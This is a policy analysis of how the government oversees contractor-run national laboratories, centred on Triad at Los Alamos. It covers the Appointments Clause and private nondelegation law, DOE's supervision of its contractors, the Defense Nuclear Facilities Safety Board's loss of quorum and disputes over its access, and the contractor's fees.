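Some work is so closely tied to the public interest that federal rules reserve it for government employees. The rules call this work an "inherently governmental function". Examples in FAR subpart 7.5 include commanding military forces, determining agency policy, setting budget priorities and awarding contracts. Clause H-15 forbids Triad to perform any such function.

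Under H-15, NNSA may also ask Triad to monitor another company working at Los Alamos. Triad can report that the company seems to be breaking its contract, but it cannot change or end that contract or process the company's invoices. A federal official decides how to respond to the report.

In 2011 the Office of Federal Procurement Policy, part of the White House budget office, issued a policy letter on how to classify harder cases. Under the letter, some functions are governmental by nature because they exercise the state's own powers, such as making an arrest. For others, the test is how much discretion the person doing the work has. That person should be a federal employee if they can commit the government to one of several courses of action, with no policy to narrow the choice and no official to review it.

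Under the letter, contractors may still do work close to a governmental decision, such as drafting policy options or evaluating bids, but agencies must supervise that work more carefully. Agencies must also keep enough skilled employees of their own to stay in control of their missions.

In weapons work, according to NNSA's *Los Alamos National Laboratory*, the laboratory is responsible for the safety and reliability of the nuclear explosive package, the part of a weapon that produces the nuclear explosion. Los Alamos designs these packages and studies how they age, but it does not decide how many weapons the country should have. Under the Atomic Energy Act, DOE can produce nuclear weapons only with the president's express consent and direction, which it must obtain at least once a year. The Nuclear Weapons Council, a group of senior defence and energy officials, coordinates plans for the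 stockpile. After Triad makes a pit, NNSA decides whether to accept it for use in a weapon.

The annual assessment of the stockpile follows the same division. The directors of Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia each report on the weapons their laboratory is responsible for, and say whether an underground nuclear test is needed to resolve any problem. The secretaries of energy and defence must send these reports to the president unchanged, although they can add comments. Only the president can order a test.

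A president would still find it hard to contradict the three directors if they all reported that they could no longer vouch for a weapon without a test. The president would keep the legal power to decide, but few people in government would know enough to challenge the directors' advice.

### Why use contractors at all?

Recruitment is the oldest argument for the model, and the contract gives Triad more freedom over pay than a federal agency would have. The original $487,000 pay limit for key managers was more than double the ceiling on most civil-service salaries. But a $25,000 signing bonus is tiny compared with what AI companies offer, and the retention payments show that contractor status alone does not keep scarce specialists at Los Alamos.

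Civil servants can do excellent research. Several physicists have won Nobel Prizes for work they did as employees of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. Nobody can say how Los Alamos would have done with federal staff. The wartime dispute over military uniforms suggests that scientists disliked joining the Army, but it is weaker evidence that they would have refused any government job.

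Continuity is another argument for the model. The Los Alamos Daily Post's *NNSA Extends Triad Management & Operating Contract* reports that NNSA called continuity an immediate need when it extended the contract. Los Alamos National Laboratory told staff it hoped the decision would let work continue "without disruption". Both were parties to the arrangement, and neither statement is evidence that contractors provide more continuity than federal staff would. A federally staffed laboratory can also keep its employees for decades. The 2018 handover supports the narrower claim that the government can remove an operator while keeping most of the laboratory's experts. Long contracts weaken this threat to the operator because they postpone the next competition.

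The argument for independent advice is that people outside the government can more easily tell it unwelcome things. The debate over the nuclear test ban treaty provides some evidence for this. In 1999, while the Clinton administration was urging the Senate to approve the treaty, Sandia's director, Paul Robinson, testified that giving up tests would mean living with uncertainty about the weapons. A federal official in his position would have been under more pressure to support the president's policy.

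But the laboratories also do the work that their advice can lead to, so directors who recommend a new weapon or a larger research programme may be recommending more money for their own laboratories. NNSA also rates the contractor every year and decides whether to extend its contract, which gives the contractor a reason not to offend it. The legal protection for the annual weapons reports is therefore more reassuring than contractor status alone, because it prevents officials from rewriting the directors' conclusions before the president reads them.

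A more basic objection is that contractor staff can come to know more than the officials who supervise them. Clause H-12 gives NNSA the right to complete access to Triad's facilities, information and staff, but this access is of limited use if officials cannot judge what they are told. There are roughly thirty contractor employees for each federal one, so NNSA cannot match the laboratories' expertise in every specialty. The official who approves a pit schedule may be choosing among options that Triad prepared, based on Triad's own cost estimates.

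The 2011 policy letter warns that a contractor's involvement can become so extensive that it pre-empts the official's decision, even when the official signs the final document. The weapons programme partly remedies this by having more than one laboratory. Los Alamos and Livermore review each other's work, and the law requires each laboratory to use "red teams", groups of experts who challenge its annual assessment. Officials can then hear a second expert opinion, although it also comes from a contractor.

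## When a contractor's staff must be appointed as federal officers

Triad chooses the people who run Los Alamos, and NNSA can only approve or reject its choices. The Constitution does not allow this arrangement for federal jobs whose holders are "officers of the United States". The Appointments Clause, in Article II, lists who may choose these officers, and private companies are not on the list.

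The president nominates the most senior officers, such as cabinet secretaries, and the Senate confirms them. For "inferior" officers, Congress can give the choice to the president alone, to a court or to the head of a department. If a company hires someone for a job that turns out to be a federal office, people affected by that person's decisions can challenge those decisions. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Appointments Clause*, a court that finds a violation may order a new administrative proceeding. A company could probably still help to find and vet candidates if the official with the power to appoint made the final choice.

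The Appointments Clause does not define an officer. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), whose opinions state the executive branch's view of the law, sets out a test in *The Test for Determining “Officer” Status Under the Appointments Clause* (2025). Under that test, a person, including a contractor's employee, needs appointment under the Clause only if they both hold a continuing position that is part of the federal government and exercise significant authority under federal law.

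### A continuing position

In the oldest of the main cases, the government sued an Army "agent of fortifications" named Maurice in 1823 over public money he had received. His job was to pay out funds as Army engineers directed. Chief Justice John Marshall, hearing the case on circuit in Virginia, found that the post was an office because its duties were important and would continue whoever held it. Maurice's appointment was invalid because a cabinet member had made it instead of the president and Senate, but the government could still sue for its money. Marshall added that a person can work for the government under a contract without becoming an officer.

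In *Hartwell*, a case from the 1860s, the Supreme Court held that a Treasury clerk was an officer under an embezzlement law and explained how an office differs from a contract. An office involves tenure, duration, pay and duties, and a superior can set those duties. A contract has a limited life and a specific object, and neither side can change its terms without the other's consent. The Los Alamos contract fits that description of a contract poorly because it covers a whole laboratory, can run for ten years, and lets NNSA change many of Triad's obligations without Triad's consent.

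In two later cases, the Court held that people working for the government were not officers because their work was occasional or temporary. The surgeon in *Germaine* (1879) examined pension applicants when the Commissioner of Pensions called on him, and received a fee for each examination. The merchant in *Auffmordt* (1890) valued imported goods in a single customs dispute. His valuation bound both the importer and the government, but his role ended with the case. So even someone with the power to make final decisions is not an officer if the job is short enough.

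It is less clear how short-lived a post must be to not count as an office. OLC says that no single factor is decisive, but it lists three that help in judging temporary posts: whether the duties would pass to a successor, how long the post is likely to last, and whether the duties are more than incidental to the government's work. OLC added the last factor so that Congress could not evade the appointment requirement by, for example, letting the Attorney General's post expire every year and then renewing it. By the same reasoning, the end date on a five-year contract is weak evidence that the work is temporary, especially if the government has had someone doing it since 1943.

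### Significant authority

Most people who work for the federal government are employees rather than officers, and the government can hire them however Congress allows. Whether someone is an officer depends on how important their powers are.

*Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) is the leading case. Congress had set up the Federal Election Commission with six voting members and let its own leaders choose four of them. The Supreme Court held that commissioners chosen this way could investigate and publish information, because Congress could have given that work to one of its own committees. They could not write rules, bring enforcement suits or decide who was eligible for public funds, because only federal officers could do those things.

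The Court has since applied the test mainly to people who act as judges inside agencies. In *Freytag* (1991), the special trial judges of the Tax Court took testimony, ran trials and enforced orders to produce evidence. The Court held that they were officers, even though in some cases a more senior judge had to enter the final decision. *Lucia* (2018) extended this to the Securities and Exchange Commission's administrative law judges, who held career posts with duties and pay set out in law. *Freytag* matters for contractors because it means that someone in a powerful job can be an officer even if a superior reviews their work.

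Some people who exercise federal power are not officers. The Supreme Court said in 1925 that deputy US marshals were not, even though they can use force, and the executive branch takes the same view of ordinary federal agents and government trial lawyers. They act for a superior who holds the legal power, and their discretion is narrow. The Court has never said exactly what separates them from the Tax Court's judges, who are officers.

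In *Lucia*, Justices Thomas and Gorsuch argued for a much lower threshold, under which anyone with a continuing statutory duty is an officer, however minor the duty. OLC rejected this reading in 2025 as inconsistent with long practice. If a majority of the Court adopted it, a contractor could no longer argue that its staff have too little authority to be officers, and would have to show that those staff work outside the government.

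### OLC's changing view of contractors

OLC has changed its position more than once on how the Appointments Clause applies to private people. The False Claims Act lets a private person, known as a relator, sue a company for defrauding the government. In 1989, OLC concluded that these whistleblower suits violated the clause because the relator exercised significant governmental power without a proper appointment.

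The Office of Legal Counsel's *The Constitutional Separation of Powers Between the President and Congress* (1996) disavowed that conclusion. It said that an officer must hold a position of employment within the federal government that carries significant authority. Independent contractors are not officers under this test because they do not hold a position of employment. OLC relied on the contrast in *Hartwell* between an office and a contract, and applied it to arbitrators, who can issue rulings that bind the government. An arbitrator is a private person who takes on one dispute and sets their own fee, so the Appointments Clause does not apply, however much money is at stake. OLC warned that giving federal power to private people could violate other constitutional rules.

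Eleven years later, the Office of Legal Counsel's *Officers of the United States Within the Meaning of the Appointments Clause* (2007) called part of this an error and argued that contractor status is no exemption in itself. Under its test, anyone whose position was continuing and carried "delegated sovereign authority" held an office, whether or not they were on the federal payroll. The opinion defined that authority as legal power to bind the government or other people for the public benefit.

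OLC still concluded that most contractors are not officers, because most only supply goods or services. It cited an 1806 debate in which Representative John Randolph proposed that the House treat government contractors as officers, which would have barred them from sitting in Congress. The House overwhelmingly rejected the idea, and one member pointed out that it would make anyone who sold the House paper and quills an officer. Even when contractors help with governmental work, what they produce usually has no legal effect until an official approves it. For example, NNSA decides whether to accept a plutonium pit that Triad has made.

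Two points in the 2007 opinion are less favourable to contractors. First, OLC counted authority over public money and government contracts among the sovereign powers, and a laboratory operator pays its subcontractors from a federal account. OLC did recognise that some management of government property is more like the work of an ordinary owner. Second, it denied that Congress could avoid the Appointments Clause by contracting out the supervision of the Justice Department. It cited Marshall, who had written that a contract to perform the duties of an established office would be an irregular appointment.

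### Does the 2025 opinion reconcile the other two?

In 2025 OLC put more weight on whether a position is inside the federal government, because the Clause covers only officers "of the United States". Courts look at who created a body and who controls it, so Congress cannot settle the question by calling the body private. If the body is outside the government, a different doctrine limits the powers it can hold. OLC presented this change in emphasis as a clarification and found "less disagreement than first appears" between its two earlier opinions.

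This argument has some merit. OLC accepted in 1996 that a label could not settle whether someone must be appointed as an officer, and in 2007 it praised that part of the earlier analysis. Under all three opinions, a contract to run the Justice Department would be invalid because the person running it would in practice be part of the government, and whistleblowers would not be subject to the Appointments Clause.

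The opinions lead to different results in a less extreme case. Suppose Congress gave a private company a permanent role in licensing AI models. The company chooses its own board, and its licensing decisions take effect at once, but a federal agency can overturn any of them. Under the 2007 reasoning, the company's licensing staff would probably hold offices, because they would have continuing power to bind the public, and OLC said then that it made no difference if a superior could review their decisions. Under the 2025 reasoning, they would not be officers, because the company is private and works under federal supervision. The 1996 opinion also supports that conclusion.

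The 2025 opinion is better read as a return to the 1996 result, with a more careful account of what counts as the government. As recently as 2019, in advice about the Federal Reserve, OLC read the older opinions as conflicting. Its new position may well be right. *Hartwell* described an office as a post "conferred by the appointment of government", and the Supreme Court has allowed private bodies to help run federal programs under supervision. But a lawyer arguing that a contractor's manager is an officer can still quote the Justice Department's 2007 opinion at length.

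OLC issued the opinion on 16 January 2025, four days before the Biden administration ended. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, pointed out that this was one day after the Justice Department had filed an appeal brief defending the whistleblower law. The timing shows that the government had an immediate use for the opinion's reasoning, but it is not an argument against that reasoning.

The Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) does not appear to have revised the opinion since. Its list of new opinions still included the opinion in early November 2026, and no later title on the list indicates a replacement. OLC does announce some changes, such as the September 2026 withdrawal of its 1998 advice on welfare reporting, which is noted on its *Opinions* page. However, it does not publish all its advice, and a future administration could change course as easily as earlier ones did. Courts also need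 not follow OLC's opinions.

### The whistleblower appeal

The most important recent ruling on how the Appointments Clause applies to private people is *Zafirov*, a False Claims Act case from Florida. In 2024 a federal district judge held that the relator, the private person suing on the government's behalf, was an officer who had not been properly appointed. The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, unanimously set that decision aside on 1 September 2026, according to Morgan Lewis' *Eleventh Circuit Rejects One Constitutional Challenge But Leaves Open Questions* (2026).

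The government won, but on narrow grounds. Ropes & Gray's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of FCA's Qui Tam Provisions* (2026) explains that relators are outside the Clause because they do not hold a "continuing position established by law". The judges had spent much of the oral argument on whether the executive branch has enough control over relators, but Akerman's *Control Was the Question, Continuity Was the Answer* (2026) notes that this issue plays almost no part in the decision.

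This limits how far a long-term contractor can rely on the case. A relator's role is temporary, much like the merchant's in *Auffmordt*, because it ends with one lawsuit. A company that runs a federal site for a decade could not make that argument. It would have to win on a ground that the court did not need, either that the company is not part of the government or that its staff lack significant authority.

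The Eleventh Circuit sent the case back for the district court to consider whether the whistleblower law violates the clauses that vest executive power in the president and require him to see that the laws are faithfully executed. Those arguments do not depend on anyone being an officer, so a contractor with power to enforce federal law might face them too. Four other appeals courts, including the full Fifth Circuit, had already rejected the Appointments Clause argument, according to Seyfarth's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of False Claims Act Qui Tam Provisions* (2026). Dinsmore's *In Zafirov, 11th Circuit Upholds FCA Qui Tam Provisions Under Appointments Clause* reports that challenges to the law were still pending in the Third and Fifth Circuits.

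### When a private company is part of the government

If OLC is right that the Clause applies only within the government, its reach depends on what counts as part of the government. The main case on that question involves Amtrak, which had refused to display a political billboard by the artist Michael Lebron. Lebron claimed that the refusal violated his right to free speech. Amtrak replied that it was a private company, which is how the statute that created it described it.

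In *Lebron* (1995) the Supreme Court held that Congress could decide Amtrak's status for matters Congress controls, such as which federal statutes applied to Amtrak, but could not use a label to remove constitutional rights. Amtrak was part of the government because Congress had created it by a special law to serve governmental objectives, and the government kept permanent authority to appoint a majority of its directors.

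Both the corporation's purpose and the permanence of federal control matter. The Court contrasted Amtrak with Conrail, a freight railway that Congress had also created and whose board also had a majority of federal appointees. Conrail was private because federal control would lapse once its debt to the government fell below half of its total debt, and because its directors had a duty to make a profit for shareholders.

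*Lebron* was a free-speech case, and the Court limited its holding accordingly. Twenty years later, in *Department of Transportation v. Association of American Railroads* (2015), it extended the reasoning to the separation of powers. Freight railways objected that Amtrak, in their view a private company, was helping to write performance standards that affected them. The Court held that Amtrak was governmental for this purpose too, based on "the practical reality of federal control and supervision". The ruling defeated the railways' claim that Congress had given regulatory power to a private body, but it also exposed Amtrak to the rules that govern federal agencies.

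The closest the Court has come to applying *Lebron* to the Appointments Clause is *Free Enterprise Fund* (2010). Congress had created a board to regulate company auditors and declared that its members were not government officials, but the Court treated them as officers of the United States. The case is a weaker precedent than it seems because both sides agreed that the board was part of the government, and the Court simply accepted this.

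OLC cautions in a footnote to the 2025 opinion that all three cases concerned government corporations, and that the exact *Lebron* formula "may not be appropriate in all circumstances". The formula fits a laboratory contractor awkwardly. On the formula alone, Triad is clearly private, because Congress did not create it and its member organisations, rather than the government, control it. But Triad exists only to run a government laboratory, on government property and with government money, so a court that cared mostly about practical control would find the question harder.

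### When a private body holds federal power

Under the private nondelegation doctrine, a body that stays outside the government may help administer a federal scheme only if it is subordinate to a federal agency.

Two coal cases define the rule. A 1935 law let the larger coal producers and a majority of miners agree on wages and hours that would bind every other producer in their district. The Supreme Court struck this down in *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), objecting especially that the law gave some businesses power over their competitors. Congress then passed a new law under which boards of coal producers proposed minimum prices and a federal commission could approve, reject or change them. The Court upheld this scheme in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940) because the boards worked under the commission and the commission set the prices.

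A federal appeals court separated the two doctrines in the same way in *Kerpen* (2018), a case about the authority that runs Washington's two main airports. The court found the Appointments Clause of little relevance to a body that was not federal, and examined the authority's powers under the nondelegation doctrine instead. OLC endorses this approach and relies on *Kerpen* for its view of private companies, but the case is an imperfect precedent for that view because Virginia and the District of Columbia created the airports authority as a public body.

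The most recent Supreme Court decision is *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) charges telecoms companies a fee to fund service for poor and rural customers, schools and libraries. A private non-profit company estimates how much the programme will need, and the FCC uses the estimate to set the fee. The appeals court had complained that the FCC almost always accepted the company's figures. The Supreme Court upheld the arrangement by six votes to three, because the company advised and administered while the FCC could change the estimates and made the final decisions.

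This is encouraging for government contractors, because federal officials often depend on a contractor's figures. Under the Court's approach, an agency that usually agrees with its contractor has not necessarily surrendered its power. The case also shows how similar a private body and a part of the government can be. The FCC chooses the non-profit's board, one of the features that made Amtrak part of the government, yet the Court analysed the non-profit as a private body.

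The doctrine is less settled than these results suggest. Justice Jackson wrote separately in *Consumers' Research* to doubt that it exists as an independent rule. In 2024 the Fifth Circuit applied it to the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, a private body that regulates racing under a federal law. The court accepted the authority's role in making rules, because a federal agency could change those rules, but held that the authority had too much independence in investigating and punishing people. Other appeals courts had upheld the law. In June 2025 the Supreme Court set aside the Fifth Circuit's judgment and told it to reconsider in light of *Consumers' Research*.

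### Too much control, or too little

A contracting arrangement can therefore fail because the government has too much control over the contractor or too little. If the government controls the company so thoroughly that it becomes part of the government, any staff with continuing and significant authority would need a proper appointment, and might also need a federal superior. In the summer of 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that a board hearing complaints from American diplomats violated the Appointments Clause because no politically accountable official could review its final decisions. A contractor's managers could face the same objection if a court treated them as officers.

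The government may instead supervise the contractor so little that a private body exercises federal power on its own. More supervision would fix this, ideally including a right to approve or overturn the contractor's decisions. But too much supervision could again raise the problem of whether the contractor's staff must be appointed as federal officers.

In practice there is a good deal of room between the two, because an agency can control a company's decisions without controlling the company itself. It can insist on approving every decision that binds outsiders while the contractor's parent organisations continue to pick its board and hire its staff. The hard cases arise when Congress or an agency wants the contractor to decide for itself, quickly and with legal effect, and also wants a say in who runs the company.

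## How the Department of Energy oversees its contractors

NNSA can order Triad to stop work and reject its choice of director, but these powers help only if officials know what is happening inside the laboratory. DOE's contractors monitor their own work, and several other bodies monitor it too. Those outside DOE can examine and criticise the work, but Congress is the only one of them that can force DOE to change it.

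| Who watches | What they can see | What they can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| The contractor | Its own staff and work | Stop or change the work |
| DOE field office | Daily work at the site | Stop the work or refuse to pay for it |
| DOE headquarters | The contractor's facilities, records and staff | Set safety rules, grant exemptions, replace the operator |
| DOE Inspector General | DOE's programmes and contracts | Recommend changes |
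| Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board | Whatever it considers necessary at defence nuclear facilities, though DOE disputes this | Recommend changes and, when it has a quorum, require a written answer |
| GAO | DOE's programmes, contracts and spending | Recommend changes |
| Congress | Reports from all of these bodies | Change the law or the budget |

### Supervision inside DOE

DOE relies first on the contractor to work out what could go wrong. At Los Alamos, for example, the operator must identify accidents that could happen when it moves radioactive material around the site, and plan how to prevent them or limit the harm. In January 2024 the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB), an independent federal agency, found that the operator's analysis left out some accidents, such as a vehicle going off a steep cliff. GAO describes the case in its September 2025 review, *Defense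 Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*. Someone else has to check a contractor's work because it can miss a hazard without hiding anything.

The federal field office at each site has the first responsibility for overseeing the contractor. Its facility representatives watch nuclear work as it happens and check that the contractor is doing it safely. When Congress failed to fund the government on time for the 2026 fiscal year, NNSA furloughed most of its federal staff while its contractors continued nuclear operations. DNFSB (2026) told the Energy Secretary in a letter of 22 April that this had not happened before in recent history.

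During the furlough, six of the National Nuclear Security Administration's seven field offices eventually kept some facility representatives on duty, but their assigned duties did not always match the contractors' work. Some contractors did significant work with little daily federal observation. By contrast, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulates commercial nuclear plants, keeps its resident inspectors at work during a shutdown. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board did not connect any accident to the furlough, so the episode is better evidence of thin supervision than of harm. Still, contractors were able to keep working without their supervisors, and the same could happen just as easily at an AI laboratory.

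DOE headquarters writes the safety rules and reviews the largest decisions. Under DOE's order on construction projects, a project that will cost more than $50 million needs approval at each main stage, such as when its design is complete. More expensive projects need approval from more senior officials. Headquarters can fine contractors and cut their fees, as the next section explains. It can also replace a contractor, as NNSA did at Los Alamos after three years of unsatisfactory ratings, according to Physics Today.

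DOE's Office of Inspector General (OIG) audits both the contractors and the officials who supervise them. In December 2025, DOE OIG (2025) criticised NNSA's handling of a new computer system for safety analysis and reporting, a far simpler project than a plutonium plant. NNSA had missed basic steps in managing the contractor. It had not decided how to measure the project's success or what the system had to do before users would accept it, and it had not completed a required assessment of the contractor's performance in the first year.

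### DOE as its own regulator

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspects companies that run commercial reactors, but DOE itself sets and enforces the safety rules at about 100 defence nuclear facilities, where contractors handle nuclear material for weapons or the waste from making them. The law describes the Energy Secretary as both "operator and regulator" of these facilities, as quoted in the DOE briefing *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (Sosson, 2026).

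DOE can exempt its sites from its own rules. NNSA's senior safety official approved permanent exemptions from basic nuclear safety requirements for two parts of the Pantex plant. There may have been good technical reasons for the exemptions, but when the Safety Board asked for the expert reviews behind the decision, NNSA refused in June 2026, saying they were for internal use.

DOE argues that it should keep the final decision on how to balance protecting the public, keeping secrets and maintaining the weapons, because its mission is broader than any safety adviser's. But the department also has production targets, such as the 30 plutonium pits that Congress wanted in 2026, and an official who is late on that target has a reason to see a safety rule as an obstacle.

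Congress created the Safety Board in 1988 as an independent critic of DOE, but left DOE in charge of the rules. According to GAO, officials had put production ahead of safety during the Cold War, and the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl then made lawmakers doubt that DOE could run its sites safely without outside oversight.

### An adviser that cannot give orders

The Safety Board is the only federal agency that independently oversees how DOE protects public health and safety at these facilities. By law it has five members, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms, with no more than three from one party. It has about 110 staff, most in technical jobs. It bases resident inspectors at five sites, including Los Alamos and Pantex, and publishes their weekly reports. Engineers report monthly on the other five sites.

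The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board cannot write rules, impose penalties or stop work. Its strongest tool is a formal recommendation, which it must publish for comment and the Secretary of Energy must answer in writing. The Secretary can reject a recommendation, as DOE did in 2019 when the Board called for safety improvements at the tritium plant at Savannah River in South Carolina. The Board then sent a letter asking for yearly reports on the upgrades that DOE was making anyway. It uses such letters much more often than formal recommendations. In the 2024 fiscal year it sent 20 letters about safety problems, ten of which required DOE to report back.

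One letter concerned a planned plutonium plant at Savannah River. The designers had assumed that workers would see, hear or smell a spill or fire and leave before they received any radiation. The Board pointed out that DOE's other plutonium plants did not rely on this assumption and asked for an explanation. Such criticism is useful and comes early enough to change a design, but it depends on the Board seeing the design and on DOE choosing to reply.

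The Board has no authority over non-nuclear facilities. If DOE put a frontier AI developer under an M&O contract, the developer would not have even an advisory body like the Board unless Congress created one.

### A Board with one member

The Board needs a quorum of three members to vote on a recommendation. It had no quorum from October 2023 to July 2024, and lost it again in January 2025. Acting chairman Thomas Summers finished his second term in October 2025, which left Patricia Lee as the only member, according to Nuclear News' *DNFSB’s Summers ends board tenure, extending agency’s loss of quorum* (2025). Exchange Monitor's *DOE still restricting access to federal nuclear defense safety watchdog* reported that Lee was still the only member in July 2026. Her term ends in October 2027.

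Congress contributed to this by barring Board members from staying after their terms ended, except to preserve a quorum. The bar was part of its response to two outside reviews in 2018, which found that hostility between members had damaged the whole agency. The National Academy of Public Administration, an independent body that the Board had hired, conducted one review, and the NRC's inspector general conducted the other. In a staff survey for 2017, the agency scored about 39 out of 100 for engagement and satisfaction.

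The agency recovered, and its score reached 70 in 2024. GAO reported that the Board had fully carried out 36 of the 41 recommendations from these and other reviews, though for 19 of them GAO relied on the NRC inspector general's own assessment. But nominating and confirming a member can take more than a year, and the new limit meant Summers could not stay on, because the Board no longer had a quorum to preserve.

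Since January 2026, when it had gone a year without a quorum, the Board has essentially been able to offer only non-binding advice. Its staff can continue their inspections, but the Board cannot issue formal recommendations or hold hearings. Its inspectors reported on an October 2026 fire at Savannah River in which the extinguishing system failed, according to La Nación's *Fire suppression system failed at a South Carolina lab on former nuclear weapons site*.

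In 2025, DOE officials told GAO that the membership of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) did not affect their daily dealings with it. By the following April, some DOE officials were citing the Board's lack of a quorum as a reason for not answering its requests, according to a letter of 29 April from DNFSB (2026). Lee replied that DOE's duty to cooperate did not depend on a quorum, and that the Board's staff could lawfully carry out some of its functions under delegated authority.

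### The dispute over what the Board may see

The law gives the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board "prompt and unfettered access" to the people, places and information it considers necessary. In the first half of 2025, the Board had no refusals to report to Congress, according to Summers (2025). In the first half of 2026, DOE explicitly refused eight requests and left others unanswered for months. In a report to Congress on 10 July, the Board called these the most significant access problems in its history (DNFSB, 2026).

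Several refusals followed a memo of 10 March 2026, in which two senior DOE officials told field offices to limit what they shared with the Board. They told staff to withhold draft safety standards and internal deliberations, and to send headquarters and its lawyers any request that might exceed the Board's authority. The officials argued that the Board could review only rules already in force, and that it had no role in the safety of the weapons or in buildings that were not defence nuclear facilities.

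The Board's reading of the law is better on the main points. The law lets the Board decide what information it needs, and allows the Secretary to refuse only people who lack a security clearance or do not need the information for their duties. DOE tried a similar restriction in 2018. Congress responded by narrowing the Secretary's power to refuse and by forbidding the Board to publish deliberative information, a ban that would be pointless if the Board could not see any. GAO later concluded that DOE had wrongly claimed the right to decide on access. The law excludes weapons safety from the Board's work, but gives the Board any weapons information it needs for the rest of its work.

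DOE is right that the Board cannot direct operations, so the Board also cannot enforce its view of the law and has to complain to Congress. Meanwhile, it has had to abandon some reviews, including one of the electrical testers that workers use on nuclear weapons at Pantex, where a stray current could be dangerous. NNSA took part in two meetings for that review, then paused its help in March while it considered whether the subject fell within the Board's authority.

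The dispute was still unresolved in November, when Neugeboren (2026) reported on it in *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access to Nevada's nuclear site*. At the Nevada test site, DOE had stopped giving the Board's staff full versions of officials' reports and access to operational databases and schedules of hazardous work.

### New safety rules

DOE began loosening its rules while the Board was losing access. According to GAO, the Secretary ordered changes to the approval process for construction projects in March 2025 to reduce the administrative burden on contractor-run laboratories. In August, NNSA set up a team to improve pit production. The team's tasks included reducing some safety requirements, simplifying waste policy and re-examining the controls that prevent accidental chain reactions.

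DOE is also revising its rule on protecting workers from radiation. The Board asked DOE for a memo from the Secretary with a title that refers to approval to "eliminate ALARA". ALARA is the principle that employers should keep radiation doses as low as reasonably achievable, even when they are already below the legal limit. By July 2026, DOE had provided neither the memo nor the draft rule. In May, it had also added expiry provisions to several of its regulations.

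Some of these changes may be sensible. A rule can be expensive to follow without protecting anyone, and the plan for pit production could remove duplicated paperwork as well as real safeguards. But DOE stopped using its established process for comments on new directives, which let its own safety experts and the Board review drafts. That makes bad changes harder to catch before they take effect.

In September 2026 a bipartisan committee of New Mexico legislators unanimously approved letters objecting to the changes. According to nuclear-news' *New Mexico lawmakers warn of ‘urgent threat’ over federal nuclear oversight shortfalls* (2026), they complained that DOE had not adequately explained the technical basis for its new safety requirements. New Mexico would have to live with the consequences of an accident at Los Alamos, but in these letters its legislators could only ask the federal government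 to intervene.

### GAO and the high-risk list

GAO has listed DOE's management and oversight of contractors as a high-risk area since 1990. It later narrowed the listing to contracts and major projects (those over $750 million) at NNSA and the Office of Environmental Management, which cleans up old nuclear sites. Smaller projects and DOE's Office of Science had improved enough to come off the list.

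GAO uses five criteria to decide whether an agency can leave its high-risk list. DOE met three in 2013. At a later review it met only one, leadership commitment, because most major projects at the two remaining offices were struggling to stay on budget and on schedule. *GAO 2025 high-risk update cites progress for DOE nuclear cleanup* (Barber, 2025) reported some improvement, but DOE was still on the list, and GAO (2026) confirmed the listing in August. The cleanup office spends about 95% of its $8 billion annual budget on contracts, so weak contract management affects almost everything it does.

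The listing is strong evidence that DOE has long had trouble controlling large projects. It is weaker evidence about safety, since a project can run years late without endangering anyone. It also does not compare contractors with federal staff, who might have managed the same projects just as badly.

GAO can draw attention to a problem for decades, but it cannot make DOE fix it. In June 2024, GAO had 27 priority recommendations for DOE. By the following spring, DOE had carried out three, including changes to its cybersecurity policy and its programme against insider threats, according to GAO (2025). GAO dropped one and added seven, so the list grew to 30.

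Congress could turn any of these recommendations into law, as it did when it strengthened the Board's right to information. But laws depend on officials to carry them out, and DOE has refused to give the Board information since then, so Congress may have to address the same dispute again.

### Too little supervision, or too much?

People inside and outside the laboratories also complain of too much supervision. Recht, Reinhardt and Cabana (2026), in *Debate*, argue over whether the national laboratories can be reformed. Cabana had defended them as a home for research that is too complex for a single university grant and too risky, or too focused on the public good, for a company. Recht and Reinhardt reply that the laboratories' structure makes them poor at this work, and that only competition from new research organisations will force them to improve.

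Their main complaint is that a laboratory director answers to too many bosses. The contractor can dismiss the director, the DOE site office enforces the rules, and other DOE offices provide the money. DOE officially encourages researchers to start companies based on their own inventions, but a researcher who wants to do so has to get through the laboratory's technology-transfer process, the contractor's conflict-of-interest process and several layers of DOE approval.

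Recht and Reinhardt also object that the law limits spending on research a laboratory chooses for itself to about 6% of its budget. The laboratories together spent about $1 billion on such research in 2025, while Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost $7.5 billion on its long-term ventures. The comparison is poor because Alphabet's figure is a loss rather than a research budget and includes Waymo, a commercial taxi service. The limit itself is a more serious problem for frontier AI, where researchers may need to change direction mid-year and spend heavily on an idea no official has approved.

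Both complaints can be true, partly because they concern different parts of DOE's work. GAO removed the Office of Science from its list, which now covers weapons and cleanup work, while Recht and Reinhardt are mostly interested in scientific research. DOE could reasonably give a physics laboratory more freedom without doing the same for a plutonium plant. The Secretary's 2025 changes to project approvals were broader, because they also applied to NNSA.

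A laboratory can also have too much paperwork and too little supervision at the same time. An approval form takes up a researcher's time whether or not the official who signs it understands the research. Supervising dangerous work requires federal staff with technical knowledge, and DOE lost more than a fifth of its workforce in 2025. Cutting forms would save time but would not bring back staff to supervise the work.

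If DOE employed the researchers directly, the laboratory director would no longer answer to a contractor. That change alone would not make supervision more independent, because DOE would still enforce its own safety rules at its own site.

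## Fees, fines and indemnity

NNSA reimburses most of Triad's costs whether or not the work goes well, so Triad has little of its own money at stake in Los Alamos. It mainly stands to gain or lose its fee. DOE can also fine an operator for breaking nuclear safety rules, and NNSA can replace it. But the government promises to cover the operator's liability for a nuclear accident, even one the operator caused.

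### From a yearly rating to a fee

Triad receives a fixed fee for running the laboratory, paid in monthly instalments, and an award fee that depends on NNSA's yearly rating. For the 2025 fiscal year, the fixed fee was $22.3 million and the award fee could reach $28.5 million, together about 2.3% of the contract's forecast cost for that year.

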